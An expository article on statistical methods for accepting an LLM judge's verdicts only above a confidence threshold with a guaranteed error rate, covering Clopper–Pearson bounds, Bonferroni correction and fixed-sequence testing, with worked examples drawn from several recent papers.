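# Accepting only some automated judgements under a guaranteed error rate: coverage, confidence bounds and corrections for multiple comparisons

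## How an error bound decides which verdicts to accept

Selective evaluation accepts an automated judge's verdicts only on items where the judge is confident, and leaves the rest to people. The judge is usually a large language model that grades another model's output. Developers adopted such judges because having people grade thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. But the judges make mistakes, and a wrong verdict looks just like a right one. Someone therefore has to set a confidence threshold for accepting verdicts without a human check, and choose it to limit the mistakes that get through.

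Conformal prediction and related methods put a proven limit on those mistakes. Conformal prediction combines a model's rough confidence scores with a modest set of labelled examples to give error guarantees that hold for any model and any data distribution. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) work through the example of an image classifier that may answer "I don't know", which poses the same statistical problem as a judge that may defer to a person.

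### Coverage and the accepted-error rate

Suppose a language model has answered several thousand quiz questions, and a second model, the judge, reads each question and its answer. For each pair, the judge outputs a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies a judge of this kind, which writes "True" or "False" without a reference answer. Its confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to those two words.

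A threshold t turns the confidence into a decision: the system accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least t and passes the others to a person. Coverage is the share of items whose verdict the system accepts. The accepted-error rate, R(t), is the probability that a verdict is wrong given that the system accepted it:

R(t) = P(verdict wrong | confidence ≥ t)

The literature does not use either name consistently. Texts on conformal prediction use "coverage" for a different quantity, the chance that a set of candidate labels contains the true one. Some papers call the accepted-error rate "selective risk". Badshah and colleagues and *SCOPE* (2026), which deals with judges that compare two responses, call it the "false discovery rate", a term from multiple testing.

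Suppose people have labelled 1,000 of the quiz answers, so we can compare the judge's verdicts on them with the truth. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Accepted verdicts | Wrong among them | Coverage | Observed accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 40% | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 64 | 80% | 8.0% |
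| none | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12.0% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces coverage, because every verdict that clears 0.90 also clears 0.80. The error rate usually rises too, but it would fall if the verdicts with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 were more accurate than those above 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates say this is why the simpler conformal methods do not apply here, since they require an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes.

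Real judges can also be wrong with high confidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines a panel of language-model judges that can mark a claim as supported or refuted, or decline to take a side. At a confidence cut-off of 0.90, the panel's coverage was 0.288. In 28 cases the panel took a side when it should have declined. These verdicts had a mean confidence of 0.902, compared with 0.933 for correct verdicts that took a side, and 16 of them had a confidence of 0.90 or more. Every cut-off in the tested range that removed these errors also removed correct verdicts, although the panel's confidence was well calibrated on claims where it should have taken a side.

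That result counts against the simplest rule, which is to accept every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.95 when the error limit is 5%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) includes this rule among its baselines and describes it as assuming perfect calibration, meaning that 95% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are right. Labelled examples make this assumption unnecessary, because the threshold then depends on how often the judge erred on them, and the confidence score only ranks the items.

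### What the guarantee states

The user picks two numbers in advance. The tolerance, α, is the highest accepted-error rate that the user will allow. The failure probability, δ, is the chance the user will take that the procedure produces a threshold that breaks the tolerance. The procedure then chooses a threshold t̂ from the calibration set, which consists of items with trusted labels kept apart from training and test data. The guarantee reads:

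P( R(t̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The accepted-error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines a "risk-controlling prediction" by this condition, for many kinds of error measures.

The statement contains one probability inside another. The inner one, R(t̂), is the probability that a future verdict accepted at this threshold will be wrong. The outer one is taken over random draws of the calibration set. Suppose many teams each draw their own 1,000 labelled answers and calibrate the same judge with α = δ = 0.05. At least 95% of the teams will get a threshold whose long-run error rate is 5% or less. Any others drew a sample on which the judge did unusually well, so their threshold is too lenient, and they cannot tell this from their data. Each team's threshold either respects the limit or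 does not. An experimenter can imitate the many teams by repeatedly splitting one labelled data set at random, and *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* reports a "guarantee success rate" for its methods.

*SCOPE* gives a weaker guarantee, that the error rate stays within α on average over calibration draws. Even the stronger guarantee averages over all accepted items, so the error rate may exceed α within one group of questions while the overall rate stays below it. Both guarantees treat the calibration labels as correct, so they limit disagreement with the labels, which may themselves be wrong.

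The guarantee also does not require any minimum coverage, so a system that accepts nothing satisfies it. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that some error measures cannot meet every tolerance on every distribution, and in such cases their procedure returns no threshold. A poor confidence score therefore reduces coverage without weakening the guarantee. It mixes right and wrong verdicts at every level of confidence, so few or no thresholds qualify, and people have to judge most cases themselves.

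### Why the draws must be independent

If we fix one threshold, say 0.90, before looking at any calibration data, whether the system accepts an item depends only on that item. If the 1,000 calibration items are also independent draws from one distribution, the accepted ones are independent draws from the population of items the system would accept. Each accepted verdict is then wrong with the same probability R, regardless of the others. Given m accepted verdicts, the number of wrong ones therefore follows a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R. Badshah and colleagues prove this step for their more elaborate acceptance rule, and everything below depends on it.

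Suppose that the 400 accepted verdicts in the example came from only 100 different questions, each entered four times in slightly different words, and that the judge gave all four versions of a question the same verdict. The 12 errors then amount to 3 errors on 100 questions. The formula derived below gives an upper bound on the true error rate of 4.8% for 12 errors in 400 but 7.6% for 3 in 100, so treating the copies as independent would understate the uncertainty.

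The condition also requires the data to come from one distribution, so the guarantee holds only while that distribution stays the same as in calibration. Harder questions next month, or a new version of the judge, would change R without changing the labelled sample. Badshah and colleagues state that calibration must be repeated whenever the task, the model under evaluation or the judge changes.

### Inverting the binomial

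At the threshold of 0.90, the judge made 12 errors in 400 accepted verdicts, or 3%, but the true error rate may well be higher. An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the calibration errors that lies above the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual choice here is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the two-sided version as by far the most widely used exact interval, where "exact" means that its confidence never falls below the stated level.

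The construction turns a question about data into a question about rates. Take any candidate value r for the true rate. If r were correct, the probability of seeing w or fewer errors in m accepted verdicts would be

F(w; m, r) = Σ C(m, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(m − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, w

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of m. This probability shrinks as r grows, since a judge that errs more often is less likely to produce so few errors. For small r the observed count is unremarkable. Somewhere further up it becomes so improbable that F drops to δ. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the value of r at which that happens:

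F(w; m, U) = δ

Any rate above U would have made a count this low rarer than δ, so the method rules it out.

The bound U fails when the true rate R lies above it, and the probability of this is less than δ. Because F falls as r rises, U can fail only when F(w; m, R) is less than δ, meaning that a count of w or fewer errors has a probability below δ under the true rate. Let w* be the largest count for which this holds. The bound then fails only if the sample contains w* errors or fewer, and the probability of that is F(w*; m, R), which is less than δ by the choice of w*. If no such count exists, the bound cannot fail.

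Nobody has to solve the equation by trial. Draw m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and call each number below r an "error". There are at most w errors exactly when the (w + 1)-th smallest number is greater than r. That number follows a Beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Hence F(w; m, r) equals the probability that such a Beta variable exceeds r, and the bound is a quantile of it:

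U = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)

Badshah and colleagues use the bound in this form, and any statistics package computes it in one call. (When every accepted verdict is wrong, w = m, the bound is simply 1.)

For 12 errors in 400, an observed rate of 3%, the upper bound at δ = 0.05 is BetaInv(0.95; 13, 388) ≈ 0.0482, so a user with a tolerance of 5% could accept the threshold. A hypothesis test gives the same decision. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 400 would contain 12 or fewer errors with probability 3.6%, which is below δ, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the judge is unsafe at this threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the hypothesis-test form and apply the same binomial tail to classifiers that may abstain.

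Exact bounds can be stricter than the user requires, as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out. Errors come in whole numbers, so the method has to round, and it always rounds towards caution. In the example, allowing 13 errors would let a judge with a true error rate of exactly 5% pass in 6.1% of samples, which is too many for δ = 0.05. The cutoff must therefore be 12, and such a judge passes in only 3.6% of samples, although the user was willing to allow 5%.

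In the other rows of the table, the bound exceeds the 5% tolerance. At a threshold of 0.95, the judge made only 2 errors in 100 verdicts, the lowest observed rate, but the bound is 6.2% because the sample is too small to rule out an error rate above 5%. At 0.80, the judge made 30 errors in 600, and the bound is 6.7%. Only the threshold of 0.90 meets the tolerance, but selecting it after comparing several thresholds does not by itself justify reporting an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence.

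### What goes wrong when the threshold is picked afterwards

That announcement would be unjustified because the proof covers only one threshold, fixed before anyone saw the data. For that threshold, the bound fails with probability at most δ. Statisticians call such a bound pointwise. In the example, the user computed five bounds and kept the one that came out well. A bound can come out well because the judge is accurate at that threshold or because the error count happened to be low. Choosing the best of the five makes a chance low count more likely.

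An extreme case gives a sense of the size of the problem. Let a developer try M different acceptance rules, each on its own fresh calibration sample, and let every one of them have a true error rate just above α. None should pass. Each is a borderline case, so it slips through with a probability of about δ, and all M fail as they should with probability (1 − δ)^M. The chance of at least one false certificate is

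1 − (1 − δ)^M

as Angelopoulos and Bates also show. With δ = 0.05 that comes to 40% for ten rules and 99.4% for a hundred.

Testing several thresholds on a single calibration set adds less risk than running the same number of independent tests, because the thresholds share most of their data. Nearly all the verdicts that clear 0.89 also clear 0.90, so if the error count is too low by chance at one threshold, it is very probably too low at the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that tests at neighbouring thresholds are highly dependent. A hundred closely spaced thresholds therefore give far fewer than a hundred separate chances of a misleadingly low count, but still more than one, particularly when they span a wide range. In the table, the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70 have only 100 of 800 accepted verdicts in common. How much the overlap reduces the risk depends on the judge and the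 spacing, so a guarantee that holds in all circumstances needs a correction that works without knowing the size of that reduction.

The procedure must control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of certifying at least one unsafe threshold among all those tested. If this rate is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration data, every certified threshold is safe. The user can then choose among them for any reason, including which has the highest coverage on the same data.

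The Bonferroni correction achieves this by testing each of the M candidates at level δ/M. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. There are at most M unsafe candidates, and each passes with probability at most δ/M, so the probability that any of them passes is at most M · δ/M = δ. This argument doesn't assume independence, so it also holds for overlapping thresholds. Equivalently, the user computes each Clopper–Pearson bound with δ/M in place of δ, and all M bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, which makes them a simultaneous bound. M has to count every threshold on the list, including those that failed.

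Bonferroni is only slightly stricter than necessary when the tests are independent. With 100 independent borderline tests at level 0.0005, the family-wise error rate is 4.9%, against the 5% allowed. The correction becomes much too strict when the tests overlap heavily. If all 100 thresholds accepted exactly the same items, the true rate would be 0.05%, a hundredth of what is allowed. Actual lists of thresholds lie somewhere between, and Angelopoulos and colleagues report that Bonferroni's family-wise error rate is typically much smaller than the allowed rate δ. Less strict corrections are designed to use more of that allowance, for instance by testing the thresholds in an order set in advance.

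### What the correction costs

With 100 candidate thresholds, each test runs at 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the bound for the earlier example of 12 errors in 400 rises to BetaInv(0.9995; 13, 388), or about 6.9%. The same judge and labels no longer meet the 5% tolerance. To pass, the judge could make at most 6 errors in 400, down from 12. If it kept erring at 3%, the user would need roughly 1,200 accepted verdicts. The example would have failed even with just two candidate thresholds, since its p-value of 3.6% is more than 0.05/2.

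Beyond 100 candidates, the bound rises slowly. With a million candidates, the same 12 errors in 400 give a bound of 10.1%, about three percentage points higher than with 100.

The pattern is easiest to see for a judge that makes no errors at all on the calibration set. With w = 0 the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − r)^n, where n is the number of accepted verdicts. The bound meets the tolerance when (1 − α)^n is at most δ/M. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − α) is negative, gives the smallest error-free sample that a user can certify:

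n ≥ ln(δ/M) / ln(1 − α)

The table gives the result, rounded up, for δ = 0.05.

| Tolerance α | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 | 76 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 | 160 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 328 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 | 1,673 |

A sample smaller than these minimums cannot certify the tolerance, however good the judge. For example, 50 accepted verdicts with no errors are too few to certify a 5% tolerance, even for one threshold fixed in advance. The minimums also assume an error-free sample. At α = 5%, one error raises the requirement from 59 to 93 accepted verdicts for a single candidate threshold, and from 149 to 196 for a hundred.

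For small α, −ln(1 − α) is close to α, so the formula is roughly

n ≈ (ln(1/δ) + ln M) / α

The number of error-free verdicts required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Making the list of candidates ten times longer adds about 10 verdicts at a tolerance of 20%, about 45 at 5% and about 229 at 1%, so a long list is harder to use under a strict limit. In an experiment on the ImageNet collection of photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues searched a grid of 1,001 thresholds with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, leaving out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. With these settings, a Bonferroni correction over the whole grid requires at least 57 error-free images at a threshold, compared with 15 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

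All these figures count accepted verdicts, so a user must label more items than they suggest. At a threshold where the judge's coverage is 10%, a user needs about 1,490 labelled items to get 149 accepted ones. With a tolerance of 1% and the same coverage and hundred candidates, the user needs about 7,570 labelled items. The strictest thresholds, where a judge is most likely to be free of errors, also accept the fewest items, so the correction may rule them out for lack of data before it reaches any threshold with useful coverage.

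## Correcting for every threshold on a fixed list: I-CALM and its forerunner

People were choosing thresholds on calibration data well before they used language models as graders. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let image classifiers answer "don't know" and searched for the threshold with the highest coverage at a guaranteed error rate. Their verdict is the label that a neural network gives a picture, and their confidence is the network's largest output score.

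### A binary search over thresholds

The algorithm sorts the m calibration images by confidence and takes the confidence of the middle image as its first threshold. It counts the accepted images and the errors among them, then computes an upper bound on the error rate from the binomial equation that defines the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the bound is below the target error rate, the search moves to a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, which is 15 steps for 25,000 images.

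The correction divides the failure probability δ by the number of steps, so with δ = 0.001 and 15 steps, each bound uses a failure probability of about 0.000067. A Bonferroni correction over all 25,000 possible thresholds would lower that to 0.00000004.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's main result is for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, where the network counts as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. They report an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9%. On separate test images, coverage was 59.35% and the error rate was 1.89%. Coverage was 38% with a target error rate of 1% and 88% with a target of 5%. When only the network's first guess counted, coverage at the 2% target was 26%.

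The published figures do not fit the stated 99.9% confidence. At the 2% target, the network accepted 59.38% of about 25,000 calibration images and got 1.81% of those wrong, which is roughly 269 errors in 14,850. For these counts, the Clopper–Pearson bound at a failure probability of 0.001/15 is about 2.3%, but the table gives 2.0%. A bound of 2.0% corresponds to a failure probability of about 5% for a single threshold. Rounding cannot explain the gap, which also appears on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, where the counts imply a bound of about 1.5% and the table gives 0.99%. All the test error rates stayed below the reported bounds, but a search run at the stated confidence would have ended at a stricter threshold, with coverage below 59%.

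### Whether a correction for 15 steps is enough

The proof also has a gap. It applies the binomial bound at each step as if the threshold had been fixed in advance, then adds up the 15 failure probabilities. But from the second step on, the threshold depends on whether earlier thresholds passed, and therefore on the error counts in the same data. *CascadeFilter* (2026) points out that, in general, bounds on single candidates are not enough when a candidate's own calibration result decides whether the search selects it. The analysis below applies that point to the 2017 algorithm and is not a published result.

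The search can visit either of two thresholds at the second step, any of four at the third, and any of thousands at the fifteenth. For the second step to be safe, the bounds at both of its possible thresholds must hold, so the union bound gives a failure probability of up to 2δ/15 for that step alone. A union bound over the steps counts only the thresholds that the search visited, even though the data determined which ones it visited.

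One repair is to correct for every threshold the search could reach. This needs an extra argument because the algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) supplies that argument for systems that check a model's chain of reasoning. It fixes a rank k in advance and uses the k-th highest confidence score as the threshold. Given that score, the k − 1 items above it are independent draws from the population of items with higher scores, so the number of errors among those k − 1 items is binomial. The bound therefore holds for each fixed rank, and testing each of G ranks at level δ/G makes all G bounds hold simultaneously. The proof assumes continuous scores, so that no two items tie.

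For the ImageNet example, correcting for all 25,000 ranks would raise the bound from about 2.3% to about 2.5%. With thousands of accepted images, the full correction gives a bound only slightly looser than the doubtful one does.

Dividing by 15 is also justified under two extra conditions: the list of thresholds is fixed before anyone sees the data, and the true error rate never falls when the threshold is lowered. Before an unsafe threshold first passes, every unsafe threshold tested must have failed. Every safe one must have passed, because a failure at a safe threshold sends the search towards stricter thresholds, which are all safe too. The search therefore reaches the unsafe threshold that passes by the same path as a search using the true error rates. That search visits the same 15 thresholds whatever the calibration data, so a union bound over those 15 is enough.

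*HyPAC* (2026), which divides annotation work between language models and people, relies on the same kind of condition to avoid any correction over its grid. But the accepted-error rate can fall as the threshold is lowered, and Geifman and El-Yaniv say they assume nothing about the confidence score. This argument therefore doesn't fully prove their theorem. If the score ranks images well, the gap probably matters little in practice.

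*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same search to identifying molecules from mass spectra, and also divides δ by the number of steps. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to answers written by language models. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, human annotators judged whether the model's answer implied the reference answer, rather than whether the two matched exactly.

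### I-CALM: 101 thresholds fixed beforehand

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, avoid the difficulty by testing every threshold on a list fixed in advance. They also study a model's own answers, not a judge's verdicts. I-CALM prompts a language model to answer factual questions only when it has good grounds. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, announces a payoff for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

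In an appendix, Zong and colleagues turn the model's stated confidence into a rule for accepting answers, with a guarantee. Whenever the model declined to answer, they asked for its best guess anyway, so every question has an answer and a confidence, and the threshold alone determines which answers are accepted. They set the threshold on the reported uncertainty u, which is 1 minus the confidence, so a higher threshold accepts more answers.

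The procedure uses 101 cut-offs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and sets δ = 0.05. For each cut-off u, it counts the calibration answers with uncertainty at most u and how many of those are wrong, then computes the Clopper–Pearson bound U(u) at the Bonferroni level 0.05/101.

For a target error rate r, the procedure picks the largest cut-off whose bound is at most r. If no cut-off qualifies, it rejects every answer.

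The chosen cut-off û inherits the guarantee because, with this correction, all 101 bounds hold together with probability at least 95%. The true error rate R(u) is then at most U(u) at every cut-off, including û. The selection rule ensures that U(û) ≤ r. Putting the two together,

R(û) ≤ U(û) ≤ r

The user may choose the target r after seeing the bounds, or report several targets at once, because the same 101 inequalities cover every target.

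That freedom covers only the rules on the list. Zong and colleagues compare three prompts, each with its own δ of 0.05. A user who wanted to pick the prompt with the highest certified coverage on the same questions would have to correct for all 303 rules across the three prompts. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, makes this kind of correction. It combines 5 confidence methods with 21 thresholds and 3 calibration sizes, and tests each of the 315 combinations at 0.05/315.

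Some researchers skip the correction and say so. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans all the distinct calibration scores with pointwise bounds at δ = 0.10 and states that it claims no simultaneous guarantee. Privacy auditing shows how much this can matter in practice. There, an auditor thresholds the scores of an attack to estimate how much a trained model leaks about its training data. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits with a known true leakage. Reporting the best threshold without correction gave a false bound in up to 19.4% of 10,000 audits, against a permitted 5%, and the share rose with larger samples. With a Bonferroni correction, the share was 0.00% in every setting. This is partly because the audit combines two separate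 bounds, which makes it conservative even with one threshold fixed in advance, when the share never exceeded 0.3%.

### What the procedure certified

Zong and colleagues applied the rule to answers by GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. They used a random 20% of PopQA's about 14,000 questions, or roughly 2,850, for calibration and the rest for testing.

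The table gives the largest certified uncertainty cut-off, followed by the coverage and the error rate among accepted answers on the test questions. All three prompts include a request for a confidence score.

| Target error rate | Payoffs for right and wrong answers | Plus a reward for abstaining | Plus reward and principles (full I-CALM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | none certified | none certified |
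| 20% | 0.08; 20%; 13% | 0.12; 25%; 17% | 0.06; 16%; 14% |
| 30% | 0.24; 43%; 24% | 0.25; 44%; 25% | 0.26; 43%; 24% |
| 40% | 0.48; 60%; 34% | 0.63; 61%; 35% | 0.74; 58%; 34% |

All nine test error rates are below their targets, but they come from a single random split. One split is not enough to tell whether a procedure fails in at most 5% of calibration draws, so the 5% guarantee depends on the proof.

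A more permissive cut-off did not always give more coverage. At the 40% target, the full I-CALM prompt had a cut-off of 0.74 and a coverage of 58%, while the simplest prompt had a stricter cut-off of 0.48 and a coverage of 60%. The prompts change how often the model reports each level of uncertainty, so their cut-offs are not comparable. The full prompt had the lowest coverage at the 20% and 40% targets, even though it was designed to improve the model's decisions about when to answer.

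The test error rates lie about five points below most targets, partly because the rule corrects for testing 101 cut-offs. At the 30% target, it accepted about 1,250 calibration answers. With that many, a cut-off passes the corrected test only if at most about 26% of the accepted answers are wrong. A single cut-off fixed in advance could have passed with about 28%. Roughly half of the safety margin therefore comes from the limited sample size and half from the correction.

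Zong and colleagues attribute the failure at 10% to the small calibration share combined with the Bonferroni correction. The correction cannot be the whole explanation, because a milder procedure they tried, which tests cut-offs in a preset order from ten starting points, each at level 0.05/10, also certified nothing at 10%. The model was wrong too often, even among its more confident answers. The cut-offs certified for 20% had test error rates of 13% to 17%, so a 10% target would have required a much stricter cut-off, with fewer answers to support it.

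At the 20% target, switching from Bonferroni to the milder procedure raised coverage from 20% to 23% for the simplest prompt and from 25% to 27% for the prompt with a reward for abstaining. With the full I-CALM prompt, the milder procedure certified no cut-off, whereas Bonferroni had certified one with 16% coverage.

### How fine to make the grid

A coarse list may skip the threshold the user needs, while a long one makes every test stricter. In large samples, the bound lies roughly z standard errors above the observed error rate, where z depends on the length of the list. At δ = 0.05, z is about 1.6 for a single preset threshold, 2.6 for 11 thresholds, 3.3 for 101 and 3.9 for 1,001. Making the list ten times finer therefore raises the bound by a little over half a standard error.

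Suppose a judge has given 3,000 verdicts with trusted labels, and the tolerance is 5%. The user's list of confidence thresholds runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The table below uses invented data and shows only the thresholds that matter, with a dash where a threshold is not on the list. In this example, no lower threshold passes on any list, and those between 0.850 and 0.855 fail on the longest one.

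| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Bound with 11 thresholds | Bound with 101 | Bound with 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 1,000 | 14 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.855 | 1,450 | 40 | – | – | 4.8% |
| 0.850 | 1,500 | 46 | – | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.840 | 1,600 | 58 | – | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.800 | 2,000 | 118 | 7.4% | 7.8% | 8.2% |

With 11 thresholds, the user has to stop at 0.900, which gives 33% coverage. The bound there is 2.7%, which leaves much of the permitted error unused, but the next threshold on the list is far too lenient. The list of 101 thresholds includes 0.850, which raises coverage to 50%. With 1,001 thresholds, 0.850 no longer passes, so the user has to use 0.855, and coverage falls to 48%.

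Going from 11 to 101 thresholds gained 500 verdicts, and going from 101 to 1,001 lost 50. With other data, a threshold just below 0.850 might have passed, giving the finest list a slight advantage, but the gain could not have exceeded the 100 verdicts between 0.840 and 0.850. A finer list also cannot help when the scores are coarse. If a model states its confidence in whole percentages, all the thresholds between two consecutive percentages accept the same items, yet the correction still counts each threshold separately.

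A long list hinders certification much more when few verdicts are available. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to judge a model's answers to mathematics problems. Its acceptance rule combines three cut-offs, with 125 combinations on the list. The calibration set had 151 problems, with a tolerance of 15% and δ = 0.05. Under the Bonferroni correction, a combination needs at least 49 accepted answers with no errors to be certified. The system found a proof for an answer in only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of 151, so on average there were too few answers for certification even if all were correct. None of 20 random partitions of the data yielded a certified rule.

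Bourigault and colleagues also chose one combination on a separate development set and tested it once on the calibration set at the full δ, which lowers the minimum to 19. This method succeeded in 12 of the 20 partitions. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it also used the development set's labels, which the Bonferroni version did not. Having more proofs also helped. When a better translator from ordinary language into Lean raised its coverage to 79% of the problems, the Bonferroni version certified a rule in 17 of 20 partitions.

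Each threshold must be fixed before the data arrive, even if the user doesn't know the scale of the confidence scores. Using every distinct score in the calibration set as a threshold would put the thresholds where the data are, but it would break this condition. *ShiftGuard* builds its grid without using the calibration or test sets. If no other data are available, the rank argument in *Certified by Abstention* lets the user fix ranks instead of scores, such as the 100th, 200th and 300th most confident items, and correct for the number of ranks. With 3,000 items and a step of 100 ranks, that makes 30 tests, and neighbouring thresholds differ by about 3.3 percentage points of coverage wherever the scores lie.

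## Testing thresholds in a fixed order: Trust or Escalate

A Bonferroni correction makes every test stricter, because the user might pick any threshold on the list. A user who tests the thresholds in an order set in advance and stops at the first failure can run every test at the full failure probability δ. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; final version at ICLR 2025) applies this method, called fixed-sequence testing, to language models that judge which of two responses is better.

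The judge reads a query and two responses, picks one, and gets a confidence score for its choice. A verdict counts as right if it matches the human label, or the majority label if several people labelled the pair. A tolerance of 10% means that accepted verdicts agree with people at least 90% of the time.

### Every threshold as a hypothesis

The method comes from Learn then Test, a general framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues for tuning a trained model so that its error rate stays below a limit. It leaves the model unchanged and treats the choice of a setting as multiple hypothesis testing.

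The user lists the candidate thresholds and attaches a null hypothesis to each one: the threshold is unsafe, R(t) > α. The calibration data then give a p-value for each threshold. For a judge with w errors in m accepted verdicts, this is the binomial probability from earlier, taken at the tolerance:

p(t) = F(w; m, α)

An unsafe threshold gets a p-value of δ or less with probability at most δ. As before, this test and the Clopper–Pearson bound give the same decision.

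The last step turns the p-values into a set of certified thresholds, using any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, such as Bonferroni. But a user needs only one good threshold, and safe thresholds usually lie next to each other, so a less conservative search is possible.

### Why the full δ is enough

Fixed-sequence testing goes through the thresholds in a preset order t₁, t₂, …, usually from strictest to loosest. It tests each one at level δ and stops at the first failure. It certifies every threshold before that failure and none after it, even if later ones would have passed.

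Let t* be the first unsafe threshold in the order. It is unknown, but it depends only on the judge, the population of items and the order. The search moves on only when a threshold passes, so the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if t* passes. Because t* is a single unsafe threshold that doesn't depend on the calibration sample, it passes with probability at most δ. The probability of certifying any unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ. If every threshold on the list is safe, a false certificate is impossible.

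The argument holds for a list of any length and any dependence between the tests. The family-wise error rate can be lower than the probability that t* passes, because a safe threshold may fail by chance and end the search before t* is tested, although Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the two are equal. When the earlier thresholds nearly always pass, the procedure uses almost the whole error allowance, unlike Bonferroni.

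In the invented example with 3,000 verdicts and a tolerance of 5%, Bonferroni over 101 thresholds certified 0.850 but rejected 0.840, where its bound was 5.4%. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ of 0.05 at each threshold, which lowers the bound at 0.840 to 4.5%. If the thresholds in between also pass, a sequence that starts at 0.900 therefore certifies 0.840 and possibly lower thresholds, raising coverage from 50% to at least 53%. Gains of this size are typical when data are plentiful. In an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues that attaches several labels to each photograph, with 4,000 calibration photographs and a tolerance of 50% false labels, the median photograph got 6 labels under fixed-sequence testing and 5 under Bonferroni.

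Jung and colleagues prove their theorem differently, and the last step of their proof has a gap. They show that the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for one fixed threshold, then apply it to a threshold selected using the data, which a pointwise bound does not justify. The argument with t* closes the gap and confirms the theorem, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the published proof. If the tolerance is 5% and the bound at the selected threshold is 3.9%, the user may claim an error rate of at most 5%, not 3.9%. The user also has to fix α before seeing the data, because t* depends on α. The Bonferroni bounds in I-CALM hold simultaneously, so they let the user claim the bound at the selected threshold and choose α after seeing the data.

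### What the order changes

The proof works for any order that the user sets without looking at the calibration data, even a random one. A bad order reduces power, the chance of certifying a threshold that is safe. The search can certify a threshold only if all those before it pass, so the thresholds most likely to pass should come first. Going from strict to loose achieves this when the accepted-error rate rises more or less steadily as the threshold loosens.

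Suppose instead that a judge is confidently wrong about one type of question, so that it errs on 15% of its 50 most confident verdicts and on 3% of the next 500. At a tolerance of 10%, a search that starts among the first 50 will very probably fail there and stop before it reaches the threshold that accepts all 550 verdicts, where the error rate is about 4%. A Bonferroni correction tests that threshold regardless of earlier results, and with so many accepted verdicts it would pass easily.

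This explains why, with the full I-CALM prompt, Bonferroni certified a cut-off that the ordered test missed. The cut-off that passed at 0.05/101 would also have passed at 0.05/10, so the ordered test must have stopped before reaching that cut-off.

When there is no natural order, Angelopoulos and colleagues split the labelled data, using one part to choose a promising order and the other to compute the p-values. The guarantee still holds because the order does not depend on the data used for testing.

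### The weak start

The strictest thresholds accept the fewest verdicts, so testing that begins with them may have too few to pass. At α = δ = 0.1, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass if all of them are right, and at least 38 if one is wrong.

Jung and colleagues define their threshold as the loosest one for which the bound is at most α at that threshold and every stricter one. They suggest starting at a value such as 0.999. At any threshold above the judge's highest score, the system accepts nothing and the bound is 100%. Anyone who applies the formula literally, starting from the top of the scale, therefore fails the first test and certifies no threshold, however good the judge is. The coverage that Jung and colleagues report shows that their experiments avoided this problem.

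Ignoring failures at the top and continuing until thresholds begin to pass breaks the guarantee, because the proof requires the search to end when t* fails. If the search can continue, each further unsafe threshold it tests adds another chance of passing one by mistake. Corrections for multiple testing are designed to control this added risk.

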